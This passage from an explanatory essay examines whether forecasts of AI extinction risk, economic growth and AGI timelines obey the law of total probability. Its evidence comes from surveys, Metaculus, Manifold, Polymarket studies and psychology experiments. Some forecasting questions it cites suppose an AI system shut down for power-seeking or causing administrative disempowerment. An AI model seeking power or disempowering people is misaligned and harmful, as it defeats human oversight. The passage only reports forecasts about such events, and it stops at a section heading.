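The number of premises can't explain why the superforecasters' estimate was so far below Carlsmith's, because both used the same six. The product of the superforecasters' May 2023 medians is twice Carlsmith's for premises 1 to 3 but about a fiftieth of his for premises 4 to 6. The two disagree most over premise 5, which he put at 40% and they put at 5%. They also put premise 6, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of ethics, at 40% against his 95%. Two coherent people could disagree about AI and about value in these ways.

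### The 2022 extinction tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks, made forecasts alone and then discussed and revised them in teams. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, report its results on AI.

The tournament itself had no conditional questions about AI extinction. A follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, asked for the probability of AGI by 2070 and the probability of extinction if AGI arrives by then. Hadshar compares the answers with the tournament forecasts of the same respondents. Their medians pass the one-sided test, P(U) ≥ P(C)P(U|C):

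| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Lowest coherent P(U) | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Stated extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Implied risk without AGI by 2070 | 0.11% | 1.0% |

The last row uses the full equation to calculate the risk of extinction without AGI by 2070, which the forecasters were not asked to estimate. For the superforecasters it is (0.225 − 0.13) / 0.87 = 0.11%. A positive risk makes sense here, since AGI might arrive in 2075 and cause extinction before 2100. The test was also easy to pass, since the superforecasters could have put extinction given AGI as high as 1.7%, and the AI experts as high as 10%, without failing it.

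The test assumes that all three questions concern the same outcome, but the outcomes are slightly different. The tournament asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or reduces the population below 5,000. The follow-up asked for "the probability of human extinction" given AGI, without mentioning a cause. Hadshar notes the difference in definition and reports that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of extinction risk when they assume AGI. But the full group of superforecasters also put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. If the follow-up respondents took their question literally, they would have answered 1% even without assuming AGI, so the assumption made no difference. They probably had AI in mind, since the question was about AGI, but the fourfold increase depends on that guess.

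A difference in dates can just as easily create an apparent violation. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2200 given AGI by 2070 is 3%. Multiplying this by 13% gives 0.39%, which exceeds the stated 0.225%. But the 0.225% covers only the years to 2100, so the comparison doesn't show incoherence.

Respondents also gave the two forecasts at different times. They stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November, during the follow-up survey. Some may have changed their minds about AI between giving P(U) and giving P(U|C).

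### One group, several probabilities of AGI

The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. This looks inconsistent with their tournament forecast of a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, since an event can't be less likely by 2070 than by 2050. Hadshar reports the 21% figure in a companion article on AI timelines.

These were different events, however. The follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform society just as profoundly. Bostrom might well say that AGI exists long before such systems do. Also, 78 superforecasters answered the follow-up question, but only about 30 answered the one about Bostrom. The two figures are compatible but not interchangeable. The median for Bostrom's affirmation rises to 75% by 2100, so the figure for 2070 lies between 21% and 75%. Multiplying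 anything above 22.5% by the 1% for extinction given AGI would break the one-sided bound, because P(C) would use a weaker definition of AGI than P(U|C).

In May 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a median probability of 40% for AGI by 2070. The same group gave 80% for APS systems by that year. If AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance that losing control of it leads to extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200 at 6%. These answers imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, which is coherent with their 1% for Carlsmith's catastrophe by 2070 because the later deadline adds 130 years. It is less clear whether the definitions of AGI and APS systems differ enough to justify the gap between 40% and 80%.

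### A contradiction about economic growth

One pair of answers in the follow-up survey is much harder to excuse. The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world economic output in some year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. In effect, this means annual growth of more than 15%. It asked how likely transformative AI was by 2070. It also asked how likely growth of that size was by 2100, using the same threshold without the label. Every future that counts for 2070 also counts for 2100, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first. The medians have it lower in every group:

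| Group | Respondents | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 58 | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 23 | 15% | 5% |

Here the medians do reveal something about individuals. If every respondent in a group had given a probability for 2100 at least as high as their probability for 2070, the group's median for 2100 would also be at least as high as its median for 2070. It was lower in each group, so at least one person in each must have been incoherent, provided the same people answered both questions. The equal numbers of respondents suggest that they did. We can't determine from the medians how many more people were incoherent.

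The label probably caused the discrepancy, because "transformative AI" makes people think of powerful machines and the many experts who expect them, while a question about economic output makes them think of centuries in which world growth never came near 15%. If so, people judged two descriptions of nearly the same event without noticing the connection. The error breaks a simpler rule than the law of total probability, but it affects any calculation that uses these numbers as P(C).

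Another gap is more striking but is weaker evidence of incoherence. Hadshar also put the tournament's forecasts into the Direct Approach, a model by the research group Epoch that estimates when transformative AI will arrive from trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. With the superforecasters' median forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress, the model gives a 53% chance by 2070, while the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. For experts, the figures are 65% and 16%.

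Nobody had asked the superforecasters whether they believed the model. If they gave it a probability m of being right, coherence required only that their overall probability be at least 0.53m, so an answer of 3.75% is coherent for anyone who gave the model a chance of about 7% or less. Most of the model's other inputs came from Epoch, and its target is human-level performance on a transformative task, which could come well before 15% growth. An older model with the superforecasters' inputs gives about 35% by 2070. Hadshar warns against reading the output as the forecasters' overall view. But the gap shows that they either rejected the model or never worked out what their forecasts about spending and algorithms might imply.

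### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but some of the assumptions behind them already look wrong. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would use $35 million of computation, but Epoch's estimate for 2023 was $60 million. The superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range, based on past trends, was 34% to 91%.

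Tournament participants also forecast when a single AI system would meet four criteria, including answering questions well across expert fields, solving programming problems like those in job interviews, and passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The superforecasters' median date was 2060. The expert questions and interview problems are no longer difficult for leading systems.

Later panels expect much faster progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In February 2026, the median superforecaster in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys, gave a 15% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The people and the definitions differ, but the second event seems at least as demanding as the first. Combining the tournament's P(U|C) with a P(C)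 from 2026 could give a misleading estimate of current extinction risk, because people who have changed their minds about when AGI will arrive may also have changed their minds about what it would do.

### Growth forecasts with and without an AI scenario

For the economists in the study by Karger and colleagues, as noted earlier, the stated forecast of US growth in 2030 and the weighted average of the three scenario forecasts agree at about 2.5%. The same calculation for the other groups and for 2050 gives larger differences:

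| Group | Implied, 2030 | Stated, 2030 | Implied, 2050 | Stated, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The largest difference is for AI experts in 2050. Their average scenario probabilities were 38.1%, 45.9% and 16.1%, and their median growth forecasts for those scenarios were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. The weighted average is 3.7%, but their stated overall forecast was 3.0%. This gap doesn't show incoherence, because the formula doesn't hold for medians. The overall median hardly responds to very high growth in the rapid scenario, so this method should often produce a stated figure below the implied one. Every stated figure in the table lies within the range of that group's three scenario forecasts.

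Economists in the survey gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they expected growth close to its recent level of 2.4%. Karger and colleagues call this an apparent tension. The forecasts are consistent because economists expected only 3.3% growth in 2030 even under rapid progress. In their written explanations, they often noted that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to affect productivity. Critics may think 3.3% is far too low for a world in which AI outperforms most workers, but that objection is to one conditional forecast and doesn't show that the economists' forecasts are incoherent.

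LEAP, a separate panel, put a shorter version of the same questions to 231 experts, about 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance instead of 10%, and slow progress 25% instead of 40%, but the median forecast for growth in 2030 was still 2.5%. By the law of total expectation, moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises expected growth by only 0.1 × (3.3 − 2.0), or 0.13 points. Rounding or a slightly different sample could hide a change that small, so the unchanged forecast need not mean that the economists failed to apply their view of AI to the economy.

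LEAP's figures also show that medians are poor inputs to the formula. The economists' median probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 25%, 50% and 20%, which add up to 95%.

### How often individuals failed

The study's most useful evidence is about individuals. Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on each respondent's answers and invited the economists, AI experts and superforecasters to reconsider any answers that failed. They told these respondents they didn't have to change anything, and offered an extra $50 to those who spent substantial time on the review. They did not contact respondents from the general public.

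The check closest to the law of total probability was far too lenient to find much incoherence. It compared the stated forecast with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts and, according to the formula in the paper's appendix, flagged a forecast only if the gap was more than five times the stated forecast. A forecast of 2.5% growth would be flagged only if the gap exceeded 12.5 percentage points. A forecast of 61% for the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, would need a gap of more than 305 points, which is impossible. The invented forecaster who said 2% when the other answers implied 4.4% would also have passed.

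Another check was stricter. It applied the range test that works for medians, and flagged anyone whose overall forecast lay outside the range of their own three scenario forecasts. Karger and colleagues removed answers that still failed this check after the chance to revise, and they used no other criterion for removal. Comparing the sample sizes before and after therefore gives the number of failures:

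| Group | Total | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 3 (4%) | 5 (7%) | 6 (9%) | 9 (13%) |
| AI experts | 52 | 5 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 4 (8%) | 3 (6%) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 3 (8%) | 3 (8%) | 1 (3%) | 4 (11%) |
| General public | 401 | 106 (26%) | 115 (29%) | 133 (33%) | 143 (36%) |

Between a quarter and just over a third of public respondents gave an overall forecast that was inconsistent with their other answers, whatever probabilities the scenarios were given. They did worse on less familiar quantities. For the share of working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, only 230 of the 401 sets of answers remained after inconsistent ones were removed.

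These figures don't show that experts are three or four times as coherent as the public. The experts' figures count only the failures that remained after an invitation to revise, so their original rate was at least this high and may have been much higher. The experts also earned $100 an hour for a survey that took eight hours on average, while members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. The check also ignores the size of the error. Someone who thinks AI will hardly affect participation might answer 62% for all three scenarios and 61.8% overall, which counts the same as an error of ten points. The check also misses anyone whose overall forecast falls in the right range but in the wrong part of it.

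Correcting or removing these answers barely changed the published results. Economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress in 2030 fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, the AI experts' fell from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the economists' overall forecast stayed at 2.5%. A survey's medians can therefore look sensible and stable even when many respondents contradict themselves.

Karger and colleagues also found a subtler kind of incoherence while studying why forecasters disagree. For some outcomes, respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles as well as medians, both overall and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each set of percentiles, then calculated what distribution the slow and moderate scenarios together must have to be consistent with those two forecasts. For some respondents, no such distribution was possible because its variance, a measure of spread,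 would have to be negative.

Suppose an economist gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expects 5% growth if it occurs, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Overall, she expects 2.5% growth, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Her average forecast for the other scenarios must then be (2.5 − 0.2 × 5) / 0.8, or about 1.9%. Even if she were certain of 1.9% growth in those scenarios, her overall standard deviation would have to be at least 1.5 points. Her overall forecast is therefore too narrow to be consistent with her forecast for rapid progress. Comparing only her central forecasts would not reveal this, since 2.5% lies between 1.9% and 5%.

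Across five outcomes and two dates, this problem affected 6% to 16% of economists' forecasts, 10% to 30% of AI experts', up to 17% of superforecasters' and 22% to 42% of the public's. These ranges come from the paper's detailed table, but its main text gives 11% to 21% for economists. Some of these cases may be artefacts, because the fitted distributions have standard shapes that may not match people's actual beliefs. Where the problem is genuine, it suggests that people's overall ranges describe the ordinary future and leave out the unusual one, even after they have given it a probability.

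## What forecasting platforms and prediction markets show

In the surveys, the same people usually answered several linked questions within one study. On public forecasting platforms, each question has its own page, anyone can answer it, and it may stay open for decades. Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On prediction markets, people trade contracts. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, people read its price as the probability of that event. A trader who notices incoherent prices can profit by correcting them, whereas a Metaculus forecaster can correct only their own answers.

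### How a Metaculus conditional pair works

Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. Each pair links two existing yes-or-no questions, a "parent" (the condition, C) and a "child" (the outcome, U). Forecasters predict how the child will resolve if the parent resolves yes and, separately, if the parent resolves no. In the launch example, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would have a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether Alphabet, Google's owner, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. The community forecast for the child was 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus points out that a third factor may drive both events, so the 12-point difference need not be an effect of Bing's success. Metaculus later allowed the child to be a number or a date, but the parent must still be a yes-or-no question.

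Metaculus scores only the branch that matches how the parent question resolved. If Bing falls short of 5% and Alphabet declines anyway, Metaculus scores the 44% forecasts like those on any question that resolved yes, and does not score the 56% forecasts.

By the law of total probability, the forecasts for the two branches and the parent question determine what the child forecast should be. If the parent forecast were 20%, the child forecast should be 0.2 × 56% + 0.8 × 44% = 46.4%. If the child's own page showed 30% instead, nobody would lose points for the mismatch, because Metaculus scores each question separately. Scoring gives a single forecaster who answers all four questions a small incentive to be coherent, but it doesn't make the crowd's forecasts coherent, because the four numbers may come from four different groups of people.

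Forecasts can also become inconsistent when they are updated at different times. After news about Bing, forecasters may return to the parent question without updating the conditional pair. They also have little reason to think hard about what would follow from an unlikely parent, because a forecaster who gives it a 5% chance expects Metaculus to ignore their "if yes" answer 95% of the time. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) drew attention to conditional questions with a 14-month tournament in which forecasters predicted both branches of about 60 of them, but the parent and child forecasts still had to be made elsewhere.

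### The AI risk series on Metaculus

In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues invited Metaculus users to answer questions from *Conditional Trees*, so that they could compare the public's forecasts with those in the study. The series has one outcome question, four nearer-term indicators, and four conditional pairs that join each indicator to the outcome. The outcome question, which a user called lbiii posted, is *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024). It stood at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. Dated forecasts for the indicators are:

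- Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 7.9% in January 2025, with 16 forecasters.
- Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) stood at 40% in November 2025, with 29 forecasters, after moving 20 points in a week.
- Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* stood at 70% in October 2024, with 12 forecasters.
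- Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), which asks whether the policy response to such a catastrophe would be insufficient, stood at 75% in December 2024, with 23 forecasters.

Community forecasts for the four conditional pairs were not available, so the Metaculus residual cannot be calculated. The other published figures still limit which conditional forecasts would be coherent. Someone who gives extinction a 2% probability and the power-seeking shutdown 70% can coherently put extinction after such a shutdown at 2.9% at most. The ceiling is 5% for the revenue condition and about 25% for administrative disempowerment. A forecast above its ceiling would conflict with the other published figures, though not necessarily with any one person's beliefs.

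The published numbers are medians, which can be far from the means. In January 2025, when the outcome question had 44 forecasters, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%, so a few people must have given very high answers. The residual could therefore have one sign when calculated from medians and the opposite sign when calculated from means.

The policy-response question has a different defect. In the original survey, the condition was that AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual, so the condition and its negation covered all possible futures. The Metaculus version assumes the catastrophe, so its two branches cover only futures in which one happens. Applying the law of total probability would require a third branch for futures without a catastrophe, along with a probability for the catastrophe.

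Other Metaculus questions allow rougher comparisons. In November 2025, a question on human extinction by 2100 from any cause, posted by jzima (2017), stood at 1% with about 1,700 forecasters, lower than the 2% for AI alone. The two forecasts are compatible because the AI question would resolve yes even if 4,000 people were left, but someone who held both would have to think that at least half of these AI catastrophes leave survivors in 2100. The gap could also come from rounding, since 1.4% and 1.6% would appear as 1% and 2%, or from the difference between a crowd of about 1,700 and one of 76.

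The Ragnarök series, which includes a question by Tamay (2018), splits the probability of an AI catastrophe into conditional questions. Forecasters give a 35% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, a 27% chance that AI is the cause if one happens, and a 22% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people. Together these imply a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that deadly. The forecast for an AI catastrophe that leaves fewer than 5,000 people is 2%, which is consistent but leaves almost no probability for one that kills 95% of humanity and leaves more than 5,000 survivors. Yet on another Metaculus question, 44 forecasters gave only a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million, about 5% of today's level. The figures could be reconciled if AI catastrophes this severe were much more likely than others to kill nearly all the survivors, but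 it is at least as likely that few forecasters compared the questions.

### Conditional markets that refund bets

A conditional market works like the refundable tickets in the betting argument. People trade on whether U happens given C, and if C doesn't happen, the market cancels the trades and returns the money. A second market does the same for U given not C. Manifold, where people trade with a play currency called mana (Ṁ), is one site with conditional markets.

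Suppose the prices match the forecasts in the running example: 30% for AGI, 10% for extinction if AGI arrives, 2% for extinction if it doesn't, and 2% for extinction overall. A trader can then take the bookmaker's side of the earlier bets, buying the overall extinction ticket and selling the two conditional tickets and a small AGI ticket, for a guaranteed profit of 2.4 cents on each $1 of payout. If enough traders did this, their trades would raise the overall price and lower the others until the prices were consistent.

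Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* puts the AI risk series in this form, with a price for extinction in each branch. Manifold also has separate markets on the conditions: administrative disempowerment (34% in December 2025, five traders), deep learning revenue (25% in February 2025, three traders) and a power-seeking shutdown (66% in May 2025, eight traders).

| Condition | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | Implied P(U) |
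|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 34% | 8% | 17% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 25% | 13% | 5% | 7% |
| AI system shut down for power-seeking by 2050 | 66% | 45% | 13% | 34% |

Manifold's price for the outcome itself was not available, so we can't calculate a residual here either. But the three numbers in the last column should be the same, and the different dates of the P(C) prices can't fully explain why they differ, because the conditional prices conflict on their own. The second row puts P(U) between 5% and 13%, whatever the chance that revenue doubles. The third row puts it between 13% and 45%, whatever the chance of a shutdown. Both can hold only if P(U) is exactly 13%, revenue is certain to double and a shutdown is certain not to happen.

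A trader could exploit this without using any other market. Assume that Manifold refunds every bet whose condition fails, and that trading doesn't move the prices. The trader buys 100 shares of "yes" on extinction in both revenue branches, for Ṁ13 and Ṁ5, and 100 shares of "no" in both shutdown branches, for Ṁ55 and Ṁ87. After refunds, one "yes" bet and one "no" bet remain, and exactly one of them pays Ṁ100 whether or not extinction occurs.

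| Future | Cost of the two surviving bets | Payout | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubles, shutdown | Ṁ68 | Ṁ100 | Ṁ32 |
| Revenue doubles, no shutdown | Ṁ100 | Ṁ100 | Ṁ0 |
| Revenue doesn't double, shutdown | Ṁ60 | Ṁ100 | Ṁ40 |
| Revenue doesn't double, no shutdown | Ṁ92 | Ṁ100 | Ṁ8 |

Apart from rounding, the trader cannot lose, but in practice the prices would move almost at once. Only two people had traded in the conditional market, for a total of Ṁ230, less than a quarter of the Ṁ1,000 that Manifold offers each newcomer. Prices set by two people are not evidence of what a crowd believes about AI, but they show that a public market can display contradictory probabilities of extinction when hardly anyone is trading.

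### Violations that researchers have measured

No one has published a count of how often forecasts or prices on AI questions violate the law of total probability. Existing measurements come from elections and sport, and most test simpler rules than that law.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025) searched for arbitrage, meaning trades that guarantee a profit, on the real-money prediction market Polymarket. It covered markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. Part of the search compared separate markets whose answers depend on each other. For example, the price of a Democratic win in Georgia should equal the sum of the prices of every possible Democratic winning margin in the state. To find such pairs, the researchers had a language model list which combinations of answers could occur together.

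For the 2024 US election, the model compared 46,360 pairs of markets and classified 1,576 as dependent. An automatic check cut these to 374, and the researchers' reading cut them to 13. Among 2,267 pairs on other subjects, the model flagged only one, about the number of named storms, which didn't meet the strict definition. None of the 13 valid pairs concerns AI. Prices in most of the 13 conflicted at times, usually when little money was available to trade, and traders made about $95,000 from four of them.

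That doesn't mean AI markets are coherent. Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets with the same topic and end date, and a condition such as AGI by 2030 usually has an earlier end date than the outcome being forecast. They also required that a set of answers in one market be true exactly when a set in the other is. AGI may change the probability of extinction without determining whether it happens, so a pair of markets on AGI and extinction wouldn't meet that requirement. Checking coherence would also require conditional markets to supply P(U|C).

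Their headline estimate is much larger, at about $40 million in profit, nearly all from mispricing within single markets. That figure warrants caution because they used average prices from completed trades and carried the last price forward for up to two and a half hours when nobody traded, so an outdated price could look like a mispricing. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, reconstructed the orders actually on offer during one week in May 2026. The "yes" and "no" sides of each question matched exactly except for 20 isolated errors in the data feed. When they counted only profits they could trace to a specific way of cashing in, they found $291,424 for the same year. The two totals measure different things, but the difference between them shows how much a count of violations can depend on the method.

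Basketball offers a cleaner test of whether linked markets are priced consistently. A team that wins by at least two points has also won, so a bet on the first event should never cost more than a bet on the second. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined 8.59 million recorded states of such pairs and found 290 episodes in which a trader could have profited. Most came in the last minutes of a game. The median return was about 1%, and traders could seldom have bet much at those prices. These markets are close to the best case for arbitrage, because the rule is easy to see and the bets pay out within hours.

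*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) studies parlays on Kalshi, another real-money exchange. A parlay pays only if several separate bets all win, so its price implies a joint probability, which is closer to the AI case. If the bets are on games that don't affect each other, the parlay's price should be the product of the individual prices. The paper reports that parlays across different games cost systematically more than that. Bettors may simply enjoy long shots, so the finding does not prove that they misjudge the probabilities. It does mean that a price for "A and B" can be too high even when the separate prices for A and B are reasonable, and the same may be true of a scenario with many steps.

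### Why gaps can survive

Closing a gap takes several trades, each with a cost. In the AGI example, the trader makes three full-size trades and one small one to earn 2.4 cents. If buying costs half a cent more than the quoted price and selling brings in half a cent less, about 0.9 cents remain, and fees could eliminate that profit.

Having to wait for a profit seems to discourage traders from correcting mispriced markets. Polymarket offers something like a natural experiment, because traders can profit immediately from one kind of mispricing but must usually wait to profit from the opposite kind. In a market on who will win an election, "yes" tokens on all the candidates should cost $1 together. If they cost 97 cents, a trader who buys the full set must usually hold it until the result to collect the 3 cents. If the "no" tokens are too cheap instead, Polymarket has a tool that converts them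 into cash and "yes" tokens immediately. In data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which the "yes" tokens were too cheap and 36 in which the "no" tokens were. Among 624 episodes whose duration they examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. About 97% of the profits they traced came from conversions.

This is good evidence that traders remove a gap when they can get their money back immediately and often leave it when they can't. For AI questions, no such tool connects a condition to an outcome, and traders may have to wait until 2100 for their money. In the best case, the Manifold trade turns Ṁ60 into Ṁ100 over about 75 years, a return of less than 1% a year, and locks up another Ṁ100 in bets that the market eventually refunds.

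Long waits also distort individual prices. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) treats prices as discounted probabilities, because a dollar at settlement is worth less than a dollar today. Nearly certain bets trade further below $1 the later they settle, and adjusting for the discount removes roughly 48% to 88% of that pattern. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that prices for rare outcomes are instead too high, because buying "yes" at a low price ties up much less money than buying "no". Suppose extinction by 2100 trades at 2% and a trader thinks the right figure is 0.25%. Buying "no" costs 98 cents and returns 99.75 cents on average, a gain of 1.8% over about 75 years. Paying interest on open bets would help, but some traders would still find better uses for their money.

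The price of a condition that settles in 2030 and the price of an outcome that settles in 2100 are distorted in different ways, so the two prices can be incoherent even if every trader's beliefs are coherent.

Prices on nested questions are the easiest to keep consistent, because the correcting trade takes only two bets. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of J.D. Vance winning the 2028 US presidential election, which would also be a Republican win. Buying "yes" on a Republican and "no" on Vance always pays at least $1, so the pair should never cost less. The same trade would work for AGI by 2030 and AGI by 2040 only if both markets used the same definition of AGI.

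Refunds further weaken the incentive to correct a price when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a trader agrees with Metaculus's 7.9% forecast for administrative disempowerment, and thinks extinction would then be 10% likely, not the 34% on Manifold. Betting "no" costs 66 cents and has an expected value of 90 cents if the condition holds. But there is a 92% chance that it won't hold and the trader will only get the 66 cents back, so the expected profit is about 1.9 cents. The trader would have to wait until 2030 to learn whether the bet counts, and until 2100 to win it. Manifold and Polymarket rely on individual traders to keep linked prices consistent, while the combinatorial markets discussed later adjust them automatically.

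## What laboratory experiments say about the causes

Linked forecasts in a survey or market may conflict because they involve different people, dates or definitions, rather than because anyone reasoned badly. Psychologists have removed most of these differences by asking each participant for all the numbers in a single sitting, usually about everyday topics such as the weather. On average, the answers fit the law of total probability surprisingly well, but individuals' answers often deviate from it widely.

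### Asking one person for all four numbers

Early tests treated the law as a description of how people think. In *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, Wyer (1970) gave 49 undergraduates nine hypothetical situations, each about one event and its relation to another. Each situation had two parts, the first making the first event seem unlikely and the second making it seem likelier. After each part, the students estimated several probabilities for the two events. The law accurately predicted the students' unconditional forecasts of the second event from their other answers, as well as how much those forecasts changed after the second part. It did better than a rival model the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1960.

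A follow-up, *Functional measurement methodology applied to a subjective probability model of cognitive functioning* (1975), supported the general idea. P(C) and P(U|C) influenced the unconditional forecast about as much as they should, but P(U|not C) needed a weight inversely proportional to its size to fit the data. Taken literally, this means that futures in which the condition didn't hold added about the same amount to the forecast, however likely the outcome was in them.

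Wyer's students had just read a text that gave them material for every answer, which probably made consistency easier. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, used events that people had to recall for themselves. They asked 62 students at University College Dublin how likely the weather in Ireland is on a random day to be, for example, cold, or rainy, or rainy if it is cold. Each student answered ten questions about each of five pairs of events, in random order, on a scale from 0 to 100. Costello and Watts dropped two students who gave the same answer throughout. They then tested the law for every pair, using each event in turn as the condition.

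In one half of the sample, the average residuals were +2 and −1 percentage points. In the other half, which saw different pairs, both averages were −2. The standard deviation was about 20 points, so the averages were small because large individual errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. On a closely related test, though, more than 60% of the values were within about five points of zero.

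The same students did much worse on another form of the law, in which the probability of a cold day must equal the probability of "cold and rainy" plus the probability of "cold and not rainy". On average, their estimates for the two parts added up to 20 to 28 points more than their estimate for the whole. This rule is mathematically equivalent to the conditional version, so an explanation has to account for why people break it even though they satisfy the conditional version on average.

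### Random error in recall

Costello and Watts propose that people estimate a probability by recalling a sample of cases and counting. Someone asked about cold days recalls some days and works out what share of them were cold. Memory is unreliable, so there is a small chance, d, of counting a cold day as not cold or the reverse. If the true probability is p, cold days counted correctly contribute (1 − d)p to the estimate and other days counted wrongly contribute d(1 − p). Adding these gives:

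average estimate = (1 − 2d)p + d

The error pulls every estimate towards 50% and has the greatest proportional effect on rare events. If the true probability p is 0.2% and the chance d of miscounting each case is 1%, the average estimate is 0.98 × 0.2% + 1%, or about 1.2%, which is six times the true figure. Out of 1,000 cases, two are real instances, but the person wrongly counts about ten of the other 998.

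The original version of this model, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), covered only unconditional probabilities. In the 2016 version, a person judging P(U|C) picks out the cases that seem to be instances of C and counts how many also seem to be instances of U. They can make a mistake at either step, so the average estimate is:

[(1 − 2d)²P(U and C) + d(1 − 2d)(P(U) + P(C)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d)P(C) + d]

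The denominator is the share of cases that the person counts as C, and the numerator is the share they count as both C and U. The law holds for any collection of cases, including the distorted one that the person's mistakes produce. On average, the person's P(C), P(U) and two conditional forecasts all describe that same distorted collection, so they satisfy the law as long as the errors in different answers are independent.

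The model treats a joint event such as "cold and rainy" as a single label that a person can misread, with the same error rate d. This error raises each joint forecast separately, so the forecasts for two parts add up to d more than the forecast for the whole. Costello and Watts tested four sums that should all have been too high by d, and the excesses ranged from 17 to 28 points, with a mean of 23.5. Four other combinations, which mix joint and conditional forecasts, should have been too high by about half as much, and their mean excess was 12 points. Students with a large excess on one sum also tended to have large excesses on the others, as expected if people differ in how error-prone they are.

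The table applies the model to an invented rare outcome, with d at 1%. It also includes the Bayesian sampler, a rival model discussed below.

| | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | Stated P(U) | Implied P(U) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5.5 |
| Random error in recall | 10.8% | 2.00% | 1.10% | 1.20% | 1.20% | 1.7 |
| Bayesian sampler | 10.8% | 2.08% | 1.10% | 1.20% | 1.20% | 1.7 |

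The average forecasts are coherent but badly wrong. The condition makes the outcome 5.5 times as likely, but the forecasts imply only 1.7 times, because both probabilities are small and each forecast is one percentage point too high. A survey with errors like these would understate how much its conditions matter, and no coherence check would reveal the problem.

The model is also relevant to the dispute about long chains of premises. Suppose someone in this example directly judges the probability of "U and C", whose true value is 0.11%. The average answer would be 1.1%, while multiplying the average P(C) by the average P(U|C) gives only 0.2%. The Dublin students' direct judgments were also higher than the products, by 10 to 14 points. Carlsmith's critics likewise expect a direct estimate to be higher than the product of the premises, but they blame the product for the difference. In this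 model, the product is much closer to the true value.

Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, dispute the model's account of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone. Under the model, if every question had the same error rate, the average estimate for "A and B" could never exceed the average for A, yet in some experiments a clear majority of people commit the fallacy. Costello and Watts later allowed a higher error rate for joint events, which solves the problem but adds an adjustable number to the model. This dispute matters less for the conditional form of the law, which contains no joint forecasts.

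A more relevant weakness is that each student answered each question only once. If half the students always overrate P(U|C) and half always underrate it, the average residual can be zero even though nobody's error is random. The Dublin results show that people share no bias in one direction, but each person's errors could still be systematic.

### The Bayesian sampler

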